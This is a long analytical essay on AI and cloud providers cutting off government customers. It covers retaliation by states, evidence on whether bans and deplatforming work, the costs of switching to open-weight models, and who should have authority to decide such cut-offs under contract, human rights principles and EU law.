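In late August Meta refused to suspend Hun Sen. Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account* quotes Meta's explanation that its rules for civil unrest don't suit lasting repression, because a suspension might never end. VOA Khmer adds that Meta did not think political violence had risen far enough above Cambodia's usual level. By that standard, a leader who threatens people constantly is less likely to be suspended than one who does so during a single crisis. The Cambodian government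 praised the decision and let Meta's representatives return, but kept the Oversight Board's members out.

The expulsion may have influenced Meta, but the company already favoured leaving the video up before Cambodia acted. Ordinary users kept Facebook, which mattered because the state controlled most other media. But the Board cites Human Rights Watch, which linked several attacks on opposition members to Hun Sen's speech. No court is known to have ruled on the dispute.

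### Europe buys elsewhere

European governments have responded more quietly, by reducing their dependence on American suppliers. Most had seen others lose a service, including the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, but had not lost one themselves. Their plans are at very different stages.

| Public body | Change | Scale | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein, a German state | From Microsoft email and Office to open-source software | Over 40,000 mailboxes, about 30,000 staff | Email finished in October 2025; most offices had switched by December |
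| Austrian armed forces | From Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, an open-source alternative | 16,000 workstations | Finished by September 2025 |
| French armed forces ministry | AI models from Mistral, a French company | The ministry and related research bodies | Agreement signed, announced January 2026 |
| European Commission | Cloud services from four European groups | Up to €180 million over six years | Contracts awarded April 2026 |
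| French state | From Zoom and Microsoft Teams to its own video service, Visio | 40,000 regular users, growing to 200,000 | Announced January 2026, for completion by 2027 |
| Denmark's digital ministry | From Microsoft Office to LibreOffice | All its staff | Announced June 2025 |

These bodies give other reasons besides fear of a cut-off. Schleswig-Holstein wants control over its data and also expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million. The French government expects to save €1 million a year for every 100,000 people who switch to Visio. Austria's army said it cared less about savings than about processing its data in-house. Denmark's minister said her ministry could return to Microsoft if the change proved too complicated.

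Half of the moves concern office software, which is probably the easiest thing to replace. The label "European" can also be misleading, since one of the Commission's four groups includes S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology and is owned by the French defence firm Thales. In spring 2025 the German army's IT company signed a seven-year agreement for open-source office software and, within weeks, bought a cloud from Google. That cloud will run on machines cut off from the internet, which should rule out a remote shutdown.

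#### What American companies offered

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could continue the service if Microsoft lost in court.

Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. Its staff live in the EU, and Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in it. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run on a cloud SAP operates with Microsoft's technology.

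These offers mainly protect customers from the US government. Microsoft's promise covers orders to suspend its European cloud, but it is unclear whether it covers sanctions on a single prosecutor. Microsoft can also still cut off a customer for breaking its terms, so the promise would not help an agency in Unit 8200's position. Storing data in a European data centre does not settle who can demand it either. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent, although he said this had not happened.

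### Which responses AI providers have met

| Response | Social media companies | AI and cloud providers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the company | Cambodia expels Meta's representatives | The US government designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| Harm its users | Uganda and Nigeria block sites; Nigeria threatens prosecutions | No known case in answer to a cut-off |
| Compel it by law | Nigeria demands a local office | The Pentagon threatens to compel supply and requires "any lawful use" in contracts |
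| Replace it | Nigeria promotes Koo | The Pentagon signs with OpenAI; Israeli military units move to Amazon and Google |

States have so far mostly threatened compulsion rather than used it. The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and its contract rule binds only companies that want its business. The June 2026 order was legally binding, but it required Anthropic to withdraw models rather than supply them, and it was not a response to a cut-off.

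No government is known to have blocked an AI service because the provider banned that government's agents. One explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve China, Russia or Iran, where many of the banned users were, so those governments have little to block. The United Arab Emirates would be a better test of whether governments retaliate, because it could put pressure on Anthropic as both an investor and a regulator. MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic publicly linked Emirati officials to a covert campaign that September, but no retaliation is publicly known.

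Governments can cut off public access to an AI service. In March 2023, in a privacy dispute, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks. If a government did the same in retaliation, individuals could use a VPN, as Ugandans did, but a hospital or bank whose software relied on the model might find the block harder to work around.

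The Ugandan and Nigerian cases suggest that users can lose access for months or years while the company holds its position. A provider that expects retaliation has to consider people who had nothing to do with the banned accounts, and it can't count on a court to restore their access quickly. It therefore has reason to be careful about evidence, but basing the decision on that threat would reward the governments most willing to harm their own citizens.

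### Whether each cut-off weakens the next

A common objection to cutting off states is that it works only for a limited time, because each cut-off leads other governments to keep a second supplier or build their own systems, which makes the next one less effective. This is plausible, since an American company can't cut off email that a government runs itself.

But many of the European plans began before the disputes of 2025, which may have sped them up but can't have caused them. Austria's army decided to change its office software in 2021, Amazon announced its European cloud in 2023, and Schleswig-Holstein's cabinet approved its switch in April 2024. All of this came before the prosecutor lost his email and before Microsoft acted against Unit 8200. Germany and France had been promoting European cloud services since 2019 as industrial policy, partly to help their own companies.

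Israel's experience supports a narrower version of the claim. Its defence computing units moved work from Microsoft to two other American companies, which protects them more from Microsoft's rules than from an American government order. The Project Nimbus terms that reportedly bar suspension of service date from 2021, so Israel seems to have sought protection before any provider had cut it off.

Comparing similar institutions before and after a cut-off would give better evidence. If fear of sanctions drove the court's software change, the court should have switched faster than international organisations in The Hague that faced no sanctions. Budget papers could show whether officials asked for money because of a particular cut-off or were already planning to spend it. A government hedging against a cut-off should start by replacing the systems whose loss would do the most harm, and pay extra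 for a backup even if the supplier is foreign. If its aim were industrial policy, it would favour domestic companies, including for products that nobody was likely to withdraw.

By that test, the French army's agreement with Mistral looks more like hedging than a ministry's new word processor does, though it also gives business to a French company. Even good evidence of hedging would not prove that the next cut-off would do less damage. Researchers would also have to measure how quickly a government with a backup resumed its work after losing its main supplier, and how much worse the replacement was. European governments may also struggle to sustain the supplier changes they announce. Munich spent about a decade moving its city administration to the open-source system Linux, then voted in 2017 to go back to Windows.

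## What studies say about whether denial works

A cut-off could do four things. It could stop a particular act, such as one hacking operation. It could make the act slower, more expensive or less effective. It could persuade a government to change its policy. Or it could expose the people involved so that others can act against them.

These effects need different evidence. To know whether a cut-off stopped an act, researchers have to find out whether the act happened anyway, as the campaign against Takaichi apparently did. To measure how much harder or more expensive a cut-off made the customer's work, they have to compare that work with and without the service. A change in government policy counts only if it would not have happened without the cut-off. Exposure works through third parties, so researchers need evidence of what platforms, editors and victims did once they knew.

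No known study has tracked a state's work before and after an AI company banned that state's users. The available evidence comes from a propaganda site that started using AI, from bans on social media and foreign news outlets, and from economic sanctions.

### What a language model was worth to a propaganda site

A ban can remove, at most, the benefit a customer got from the service. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) estimated that benefit in *Generative propaganda* for DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its ordinary articles, published under the names of invented journalists, provided cover for fabricated stories about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one fabricated story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

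Until September 2023 the operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September the wording became original, and one article published that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The operators also used the model to slant stories and score their importance. The researchers had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before anyone exposed it. They compared articles from before and after the switch, using a total of 22,889 from between April and November.

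With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The site had been unusually quiet for two months before the switch, so the researchers made the estimate of output more cautious by using the busier period before that as their baseline.

The researchers tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a set of ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

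AI therefore helped the operators publish more articles without making them more convincing. If OpenAI had banned them and they had found no other model, their output might have fallen to about 42 percent of its new level (1 divided by 2.4). The actual drop would probably have been smaller, because they could have switched models. Something else may also have changed at the site in September, and the researchers had no similar site without AI for comparison. Most of the lost articles would have been padding rather than the fabricated stories the operation existed to spread. However, GPT-3 mainly rewrote other people's work, and current models can do much more of an operator's job, so a ban today might have a larger effect.

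### Removing accounts and blocking websites

In May 2017, Ukraine ordered internet companies to block VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Golovchenko's *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* uses the block as a natural experiment, comparing users living within 50 km of Crimea, on the Ukrainian side, with users in Crimea, where the block did not apply. In a summary for The Journal of Politics (2021), he reports that at least 90 percent of users in the blocked area were still logging in a month later, probably through VPNs. But they posted much less, and the drop was as large among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones. He concludes that a few extra seconds of effort affected posting more than users' political views did.

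Dek, Kononova and Marchenko examined the same block for a NATO research centre in *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*. According to *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (Euromaidan Press, 2019), they analysed more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles and found that the number of active users had fallen to about a third, and that those who remained had become more radical and more hostile to Ukraine. This seems to conflict with Golovchenko's finding that politics made little difference, but he studied only people near Crimea, and the most committed users may have been the most likely to stay.

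The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik on 2 March 2022. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, analysed 677,780 tweets about the war in Ukraine by 146,633 users in seven European countries, some outside the EU. They compared how posting changed inside and outside the EU among users who had interacted with the two outlets, or with people who had. Pro-Russian output fell by 21.7 percent among these users in the EU. Among all EU users it fell by 13.6 percent, but that figure is less certain because the invasion itself may have changed opinion more inside the EU.

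The most useful result for AI bans is that other regular producers of pro-Russian tweets cut their output by 14.5 percent instead of filling the gap, perhaps because they had relied on RT and Sputnik for stories. An earlier version of the research, *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), found instead that the effect soon faded and other suppliers became more active. Because the result changed this much between versions, it isn't a firm basis for policy, even though the newer version has a better comparison group. The newer version also covers only two weeks after the ban and can't show whether people moved to other platforms.

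YouTube's worldwide ban on Russian state media was the company's own decision, as most AI bans are. *Information control on YouTube during Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and Raaschou-Pedersen, 2025) studied more than 12 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. The ban ended activity on the channels it covered, but users looked for similar content, and smaller pro-Kremlin channels gained engagement.

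Facebook's removals of hate groups had a more lasting effect. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Meta, studied six occasions on which the company removed several hundred core members of a group at once (*Disrupting hate*, 2023). Because the removals happened on different dates, the researchers could compare the audience of a group that had just lost its core members with the audiences of groups that had not yet lost theirs. The 26,359 people in the sample had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. After a removal, they saw nearly half an item fewer per day, or about 10 percent less. The people closest to the removed members at first viewed and posted more hate, but within two months they too had cut back.

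In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon and other companies withdrew the services that kept Parler online. The social network, which was popular with the far right, stayed offline for about six weeks. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed 112,705 people across many websites. Rivals such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe sites rose while Parler was down.

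*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that researchers disagree on whether such removals work. This is partly because they measure different things. Thomas and Wahedi could see only Facebook, so anyone who moved their hateful posts to Telegram would have counted as an improvement. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could follow people who moved to another platform.

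| Case | What people lost | How closely it resembles a banned AI account |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte in Ukraine | Easy access to a social network | Partly. Extra effort put off casual users, but an operator is paid to make the effort |
| RT and Sputnik in the EU | A source of stories to repeat | Weakly. An operator who loses a model still has its instructions and its audience |
| Russian state media on YouTube | Channels to watch | Weakly. A company made the decision, but the study followed viewers, not propagandists |
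| Hate groups on Facebook | Leaders and organisers | Partly. Investigators linked accounts and removed them together, as AI companies do |
| Parler | The hosting that kept a website running | Most closely. Providers withdrew a tool from a customer, though the study followed Parler's users |

Social media bans separate a speaker from an audience, and the "Fish Food" tweets suggested that an audience is harder to replace than a tool for writing posts. AI bans are therefore probably less effective than the social media bans that were studied, except where the operator had built software around one particular model.

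### How far behind the open-weight fallback is

A customer that loses access to every leading closed model can still run an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

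Most other estimates of the lag are longer than three months. In May Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag since January at four months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's self-reported benchmarks suggested about two. CAISI used some unpublished tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* also found a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months) across 17 benchmarks. Three months may therefore understate the disadvantage in real work.

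For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of only four to five months on a set of narrower tasks. But a model that lags can still be good enough to build attacks. Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A hacking group banned from Claude could use an open-weight model in the same way.

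### What a switch would cost

The cost of a cut-off has two parts: what the customer loses while it switches, and what it keeps losing afterwards if the replacement is worse. Over one year:

cost = V × s + V × q × (12 − s)

Here V is the service's monthly value to the customer, s is the number of months the customer goes without a working model, and q is the share of V the customer loses because the replacement is worse.

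A hypothetical ministry gets $1 million a month of value from a model. It would need half a month to move to an equally good rival, or two months to install an open-weight model on its own machines. For each month that the replacement lags behind the original model, the ministry loses 5 percent of that value. These figures are assumptions, except for the lags, which come from measurements rounded to whole months.

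| Replacement | Lost while switching | Lost afterwards | Total | Share of the year's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equal rival | $0.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million | 4% |
| Best open-weight model, 3 months behind | $2 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | 29% |
| Best American open-weight model, 6 months behind | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | 42% |
| Open-weight model 8 months behind, as CAISI estimated | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | 50% |

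With these numbers, the ministry loses one-seventh as much if one provider refuses it as it would if every leading provider did. The American row is relevant to an agency that can't use Chinese models.

A customer that has its replacement running before the cut-off loses nothing while switching, and Unit 8200 seems to have moved its data in time. For a prepared customer, moving to an equal rival would cost nothing and falling back on the best open-weight model would cost $1.8 million, though a lower price could offset some of that loss. In September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model at 60 percent of the price of the leading closed model, but a ministry running its own copy would also have to pay for hardware and staff.

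The 5 percent figure is the weakest assumption, because the actual loss depends so much on the task. DC Weekly's copied articles persuaded readers as well as its AI-written ones, so a site like that would lose almost nothing by using a model a few months old. A team searching for unknown software flaws might lose far more than 5 percent a month if only the newest models could find them. A cut-off is therefore likely to cause the most lasting disruption to work that needs the best available model, and very little to routine propaganda.

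### Whether the cost changes a government's mind

Even $6 million is a small sum for most defence ministries. Research on economic sanctions is the closest evidence on whether denying a state something it wants changes its behaviour.

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The third edition of their book, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), analyses 174 cases, but the argument over their count began with an earlier edition, which found 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, about a third. They scored each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and called a case a success if it got nine or more out of 16.

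Robert Pape, a political scientist, reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 percent of all the cases. *The Sanctions Dud*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises his objections: direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the 40, the target never made the concessions demanded in eight, and six were trade disputes. Elliott defended the original study, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

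Much of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If a country gives in after both an embargo and an invasion, the scoring system can still count the embargo as a success, while Pape attributes the result to the invasion. His approach is better for judging what sanctions can do alone, which is the relevant question for an AI company because it can't use military force. But it may be too strict about sanctions that helped without being decisive. The eight cases without concessions weaken the original count more, because they aren't successes however credit is assigned.

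Both sides counted only sanctions that governments had imposed. A state that expects severe sanctions may give in at the threat, so the sanctions that go ahead tend to target states that have already decided they can withstand them. Counting only those cases makes sanctions look weaker than they are. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, therefore recorded threats as well. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, suggest that ignoring threats may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about what makes sanctions succeed.

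*Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, a later study using the same data, found that threats succeed much more often when sanctions would cost the target more. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two sides were less uncertain about each other and when a leader would suffer more politically at home for backing down.

By that standard, an AI company acting alone is in a weak position to threaten a government, because the customer can usually switch to an equally good rival. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The company also can't threaten a state-linked user it hasn't yet discovered. The success rates for sanctions, whether one third or Pape's 4 percent, are hard to apply directly to AI cut-offs, because sanctions can block a large share of a country's trade and a cut-off withdraws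 one product.

Providers have an advantage over governments that impose sanctions because they usually ask for less. Governments often use sanctions to demand that another government withdraw an army or give up a weapons programme, whereas a provider may ask a ministry only to stop one use of its software. An official might agree to that quietly after a call from the provider's lawyers. Microsoft's action against Israel's defence ministry may have made such calls more persuasive, because other customers now know that the company will act. This is plausible, but nobody has published evidence of a ministry giving up a use for that reason.

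### What exposure adds

There is even less evidence on whether exposure works. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed that DC Weekly was a Russian front. Over the following months, several similar sites appeared that posed as news outlets in other American cities and used the same methods, including AI. Wack and colleagues cite this as a sign of how easily AI lets operators start again. The operators lost the DC Weekly name and probably some readers, but they could evidently still publish. The study's data end in November 2023, so they can't show whether fewer people believed or shared the site's stories after the BBC's report.

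AI companies could learn more about whether bans work than outside researchers can. The Facebook study was possible because Meta removed groups on different dates, for reasons unrelated to how their audiences were behaving. A company that bans several influence operations a month could record when each ban took effect and track how often the operation's known websites and accounts posted afterward. Where no victim needed an urgent warning, it could also choose at random which cases to publish immediately and which to publish a month later. Comparing the two groups during that month would show what effect publicity had beyond that of losing access to the model.

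## Who has the right to decide, and by what procedure

A provider's right to cut off a government does not depend solely on the practical effect, since a cut-off that stops an operation may still be an abuse of power and one that the government works around within a week may be legitimate. Most published arguments about who should decide concern Anthropic and the Pentagon, but a good argument should also hold for Microsoft, OpenAI and companies whose principles are less appealing.

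### Reasons to let providers refuse

The simplest argument for a provider's right to refuse a sale is freedom of contract. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro writes that the military decides what to buy and companies decide what they are willing to sell. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, agrees in principle that Anthropic can keep its limits, the Pentagon can find another vendor, and neither may "conscript the other".

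Freedom of contract is a good basis for refusing a customer before the two sides sign a contract, but a weaker one afterwards. A company that is free to refuse is also free to give up that right in a contract, as Google and Amazon reportedly did in Project Nimbus. Freedom of contract also allows refusals for bad reasons. For example, a company could refuse a ministry because the minister had annoyed the chief executive.

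A related argument is that refusal is a form of speech, but the D.C. Circuit did not extend the protection for Anthropic's public criticism to its refusal of a contract term. The speech objection would be stronger if a government forced a developer to retrain a model, although American courts have not settled whether a model's output is its developer's speech.

Human rights standards give a company a reason to cut off a government customer that doesn't depend on the company's own preferences. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights whatever the local government does. The principles aren't legally binding, but their definition of a company's business relationships includes state bodies, so they cover sales to a ministry.

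Principle 19 tells a company how to respond to abuse, depending on how closely it is involved:

- If the company causes the abuse, it should stop.
- If it contributes, it should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm. Leverage means the ability to change the wrongdoer's behaviour.
- If it has not contributed but its product is directly linked to the abuse, it should use any leverage it has and try to gain more, for example by offering incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people's rights.

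A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm and should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. The principles also recommend independent expert advice in complex cases.

Microsoft's engineers reportedly helped design the area of Azure where Unit 8200 kept its recordings. If so, Microsoft arguably contributed to the surveillance, and had to end that contribution as well as use its influence over the customer. A provider has little leverage over a customer that can move its data within days, so Principle 19 points towards leaving, even though this may not help the people under surveillance. That won't satisfy someone who cares only about results, but we don't usually excuse an accomplice because someone else could have done the same thing.

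The same principles also count against some cut-offs. Under them, companies should not undermine a state's ability to meet its human rights obligations, including by weakening judicial processes. The International Criminal Court isn't a state, but states use it to prosecute atrocities, so a provider needs a better reason to disconnect the court's prosecutor than to disconnect a surveillance unit.

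Developers also know things about their models that customers may not, which is the basis of Anthropic's worry about unreliable autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) granted that autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. He wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

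A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes the problem as a one-in-a-million chance that a model does something unpredictable. Over 10,000 independent decisions, that would mean about a 1 percent chance of at least one failure. Whether 1 percent is too high depends on what the failure would be (Axios mentions firing on a civilian flight) and on how often soldiers would make a comparable mistake. Anthropic knows more than the military about its model, but less about how soldiers would perform in its place.

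Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) replies that autonomous systems in Ukraine already achieve target engagement rates three to four times higher, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. That figure doesn't measure how often the systems hit the wrong target, and the success of a specialised drone is little evidence of how Claude would perform. Still, knowing a model's faults gives a developer better grounds for a warning than for a permanent veto. That knowledge also doesn't support Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance, because a more reliable model would make such surveillance easier.

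### Reasons to leave the decision to governments

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said the department would not let one company dictate policies beyond what Congress had passed. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) adds that radar, jet engines and GPS came from private industry, but the companies had no veto over their military use, and that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters. Rozenshtein similarly argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions.

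Michael's argument would be stronger if Congress had decided the matter. Rozenshtein notes that Congress has imposed some reporting requirements but has set no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. Amodei's example of this gap is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Congress hasn't decided whether to allow this, so a company that objects to it isn't overruling Congress.

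Elections are a weak check on secret programmes and give foreigners no say. Most Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so the Israeli government's accountability to its voters does little to protect the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded.

Rozenshtein offers a useful test for anyone who sides with Anthropic mainly because of who is president. In the hypothetical, it is 2029, a different administration is using models from Elon Musk's company xAI, and xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Rozenshtein thinks the president should be able to drop xAI, and that seems right. But the example shows only that the government needs to be able to stop using a provider, not that xAI has no right to refuse. It also shows a difference between two arguments that look alike in Anthropic's case. Freedom of contract protects xAI's refusal just as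 well as Anthropic's, whereas the UN principles would give xAI little support.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects to relying on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO" to decide whether AI should identify bombing targets. It notes that Claude's constitution, the public document describing how Anthropic wants the model to behave, doesn't govern the version the military uses. It also cites accounts that Claude remained US Central Command's main AI tool during the March 2026 strikes on Iran, after Trump's ban, because it was too deeply integrated to remove. So neither the company's published principles nor the president's order controlled what the model did that month. This is a good argument for public rules, but it doesn't favour a defence secretary's sole discretion over a chief executive's.

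Another objection is that a few companies supply much of the world's email, cloud storage and best AI models, so their private rules can work like public ones. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that imitating courts and constitutions can improve how companies use their power but does not justify their holding it. It calls for binding public rules and ways for the people affected to contest them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a military version of the problem, in which a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal limit the choices of a sovereign state's armed forces.

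Market concentration is a bigger worry with cloud companies than with model developers. Nayara's staff lost their email, while the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours. Concentration is mainly a reason for warnings, outside review and backup suppliers, rather than for a duty to serve every government. Such a duty would prevent arbitrary refusals, but it would also have obliged Microsoft to keep hosting Unit 8200's recordings.

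Finally, a provider may enforce its limits in ways that serve its profits or its home country's interests. Amodei's statement gives this suspicion some support. He lists cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party among Anthropic's services to American security, and he supports lawful foreign intelligence work while opposing domestic mass surveillance. The UN principles protect foreigners as much as Americans, so they can't justify a limit that covers only Americans. But Anthropic gave up revenue in both disputes and refused its own government in one. A provider with mixed motives can still make the right decision, but those motives are a good reason to have someone else check it.

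### Whether the customer changes the answer

A provider has more reason to defer to a democracy than to an autocracy, because a democracy's courts, legislators and journalists can correct abuses. That reason is weaker when they cannot examine the use in question, as may happen with a secret programme aimed at foreigners. Respect for voters' choices is no reason to defer to an autocracy, but its public still needs working hospitals and payment systems, so a provider has more reason to cut off a police database than a whole government.

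Militaries and health ministries pose different risks. The UN principles judge the severity of an abuse by its scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied. A mistaken airstrike is among the hardest harms to remedy, while cutting off a health ministry may do more harm than continuing to serve it. But the department's name is only a rough guide, since armies run hospitals and a health ministry could use a model to identify patients for the police. The provider should therefore judge how the model is being used and, if it cuts off a harmful use, disable as little else as possible.

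A government that hides its identity with false accounts deserves no deference, because it can't claim a public mandate for what it does through them and has usually deceived the provider. But a person whom investigators mistake for its agent needs a way to appeal more than any ministry does, because ministries have lawyers and ambassadors.

### What a fair procedure includes

Notice means telling the customer before access ends. Giving reasons means saying which rule the customer broke and how. Disclosing evidence goes further by giving the customer enough material to answer the accusation. In an appeal, the company reconsiders its decision, preferably through someone who did not make it. In an independent review, someone outside the company makes a decision that the company can't overrule.

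Proportionality means choosing the mildest measure that solves the problem, such as disabling one subscription. An orderly wind-down gives the customer time to retrieve data and move essential work. The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, expects a company to consider how its withdrawal will affect people, whatever its reason for leaving. It wrote this for supply chains, but a withdrawal can affect a hospital's patients much as it affects a factory's workers. The activity that caused the cut-off warrants less time, because a surveillance unit could use that time to move its archive.

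### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, makes several of these duties compulsory. Under Article 14, intermediaries must enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Article 17 requires hosting services, including cloud storage, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. They must state the facts and the rule they relied on, and explain how to challenge the decision. Most online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also offer a free complaints system and engage with outside dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind them.

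It isn't obvious how the Digital Services Act (DSA) should classify a chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers prompts, including by searching the web. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, ChatGPT's search function is now subject to duties on risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits, data access and transparency. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the deadline for compliance as January 2027. These duties concern the service as a whole and don't give banned users a right to appeal, though an auditor could ask how often OpenAI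 bans people by mistake.

Most of the best-known cut-offs would fall outside the EU's Digital Services Act. It protects users who are established or located in the EU, which excludes a police employee in China and Israel's defence ministry, even though the ministry's data was in the Netherlands. A European ministry could qualify. But Article 17 applies only when the provider objects to the customer's content, so it would not cover a Munich company that Anthropic excludes because of its owner.

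The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers leave a cloud service. As adopted, it caps the customer's notice period at two months, normally allows 30 days for the move, and then gives the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. Ministries can also use these rights, but they apply when a customer chooses to switch, not when a provider ends the service, so they would not clearly have helped Nayara even if it had been European. The act also restricts unfair terms about data, including some that allow termination at unreasonably short notice, but that rule protects businesses rather than government departments. It is unclear whether the switching rules cover a model sold through an API, as distinct from the cloud it runs on.

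### Four cases against the standards

The marks below are based on what the parties have made public. In the last case, a government made the decision, and the same standards apply to it.

| Standard | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | OpenAI and the Takaichi account | Microsoft and Nayara | US government and Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partly: Microsoft told the ministry, but it is unclear how far ahead | No: no warning reported | No, according to Nayara | No: almost immediate |
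| Reasons | Yes: a breach of terms, according to press sources | Partly: OpenAI published them, but what it told the user is unknown | Partly: sanctions, but they evidently left a choice | Partly: a legal basis without details of the concern |
| Evidence | Unknown: Microsoft has not said which records it showed | Partly: public posts, but no login records | Yes: the sanctions listing was public | No: the letter contained none |
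| Appeal | Partly: the ministry could try to show that its use complied | Partly: OpenAI's terms allow an appeal, but only to OpenAI | Unknown: no internal route reported | Partly: Anthropic could only negotiate |
| Independent review | Partly: an outside law firm, which Microsoft hired | No: none known | Partly: Nayara sued, but the court never ruled | No: the order ended before any ruling |
| Proportionality | Yes: other services continued | Yes: the ban answered a specific plan | No: staff lost email and data | No: it covered all foreigners |
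| Orderly wind-down | Unknown: the unit had apparently moved its data already | Not needed: no public service relied on the account | No: Nayara had to find new email at once | No: automated jobs stopped halfway |

Adding up the marks would mislead, because a missing safeguard can be reasonable in one case and careless in another. OpenAI had good reason not to warn its user, but Microsoft had less reason not to warn Nayara, whose sanctions listing was public. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down in the June case. Real urgency could excuse that deadline, but not leaving out the details of the concern, which the government could have sent later.

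All seven standards protect the customer. In the Israeli case, the customer was accused of abuse, and the people whose calls it recorded had no say. Under the UN principles, companies should consult people who may be affected or, if that isn't possible, independent experts such as human rights defenders. A fair procedure should also let affected people ask for a cut-off and learn what the provider decided.

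### When a warning would defeat the purpose

A covert operator who learns of a ban in advance can copy their work, open new accounts and alert colleagues. Explaining the ban in detail can also help them, because it shows what gave them away and what to hide next time.

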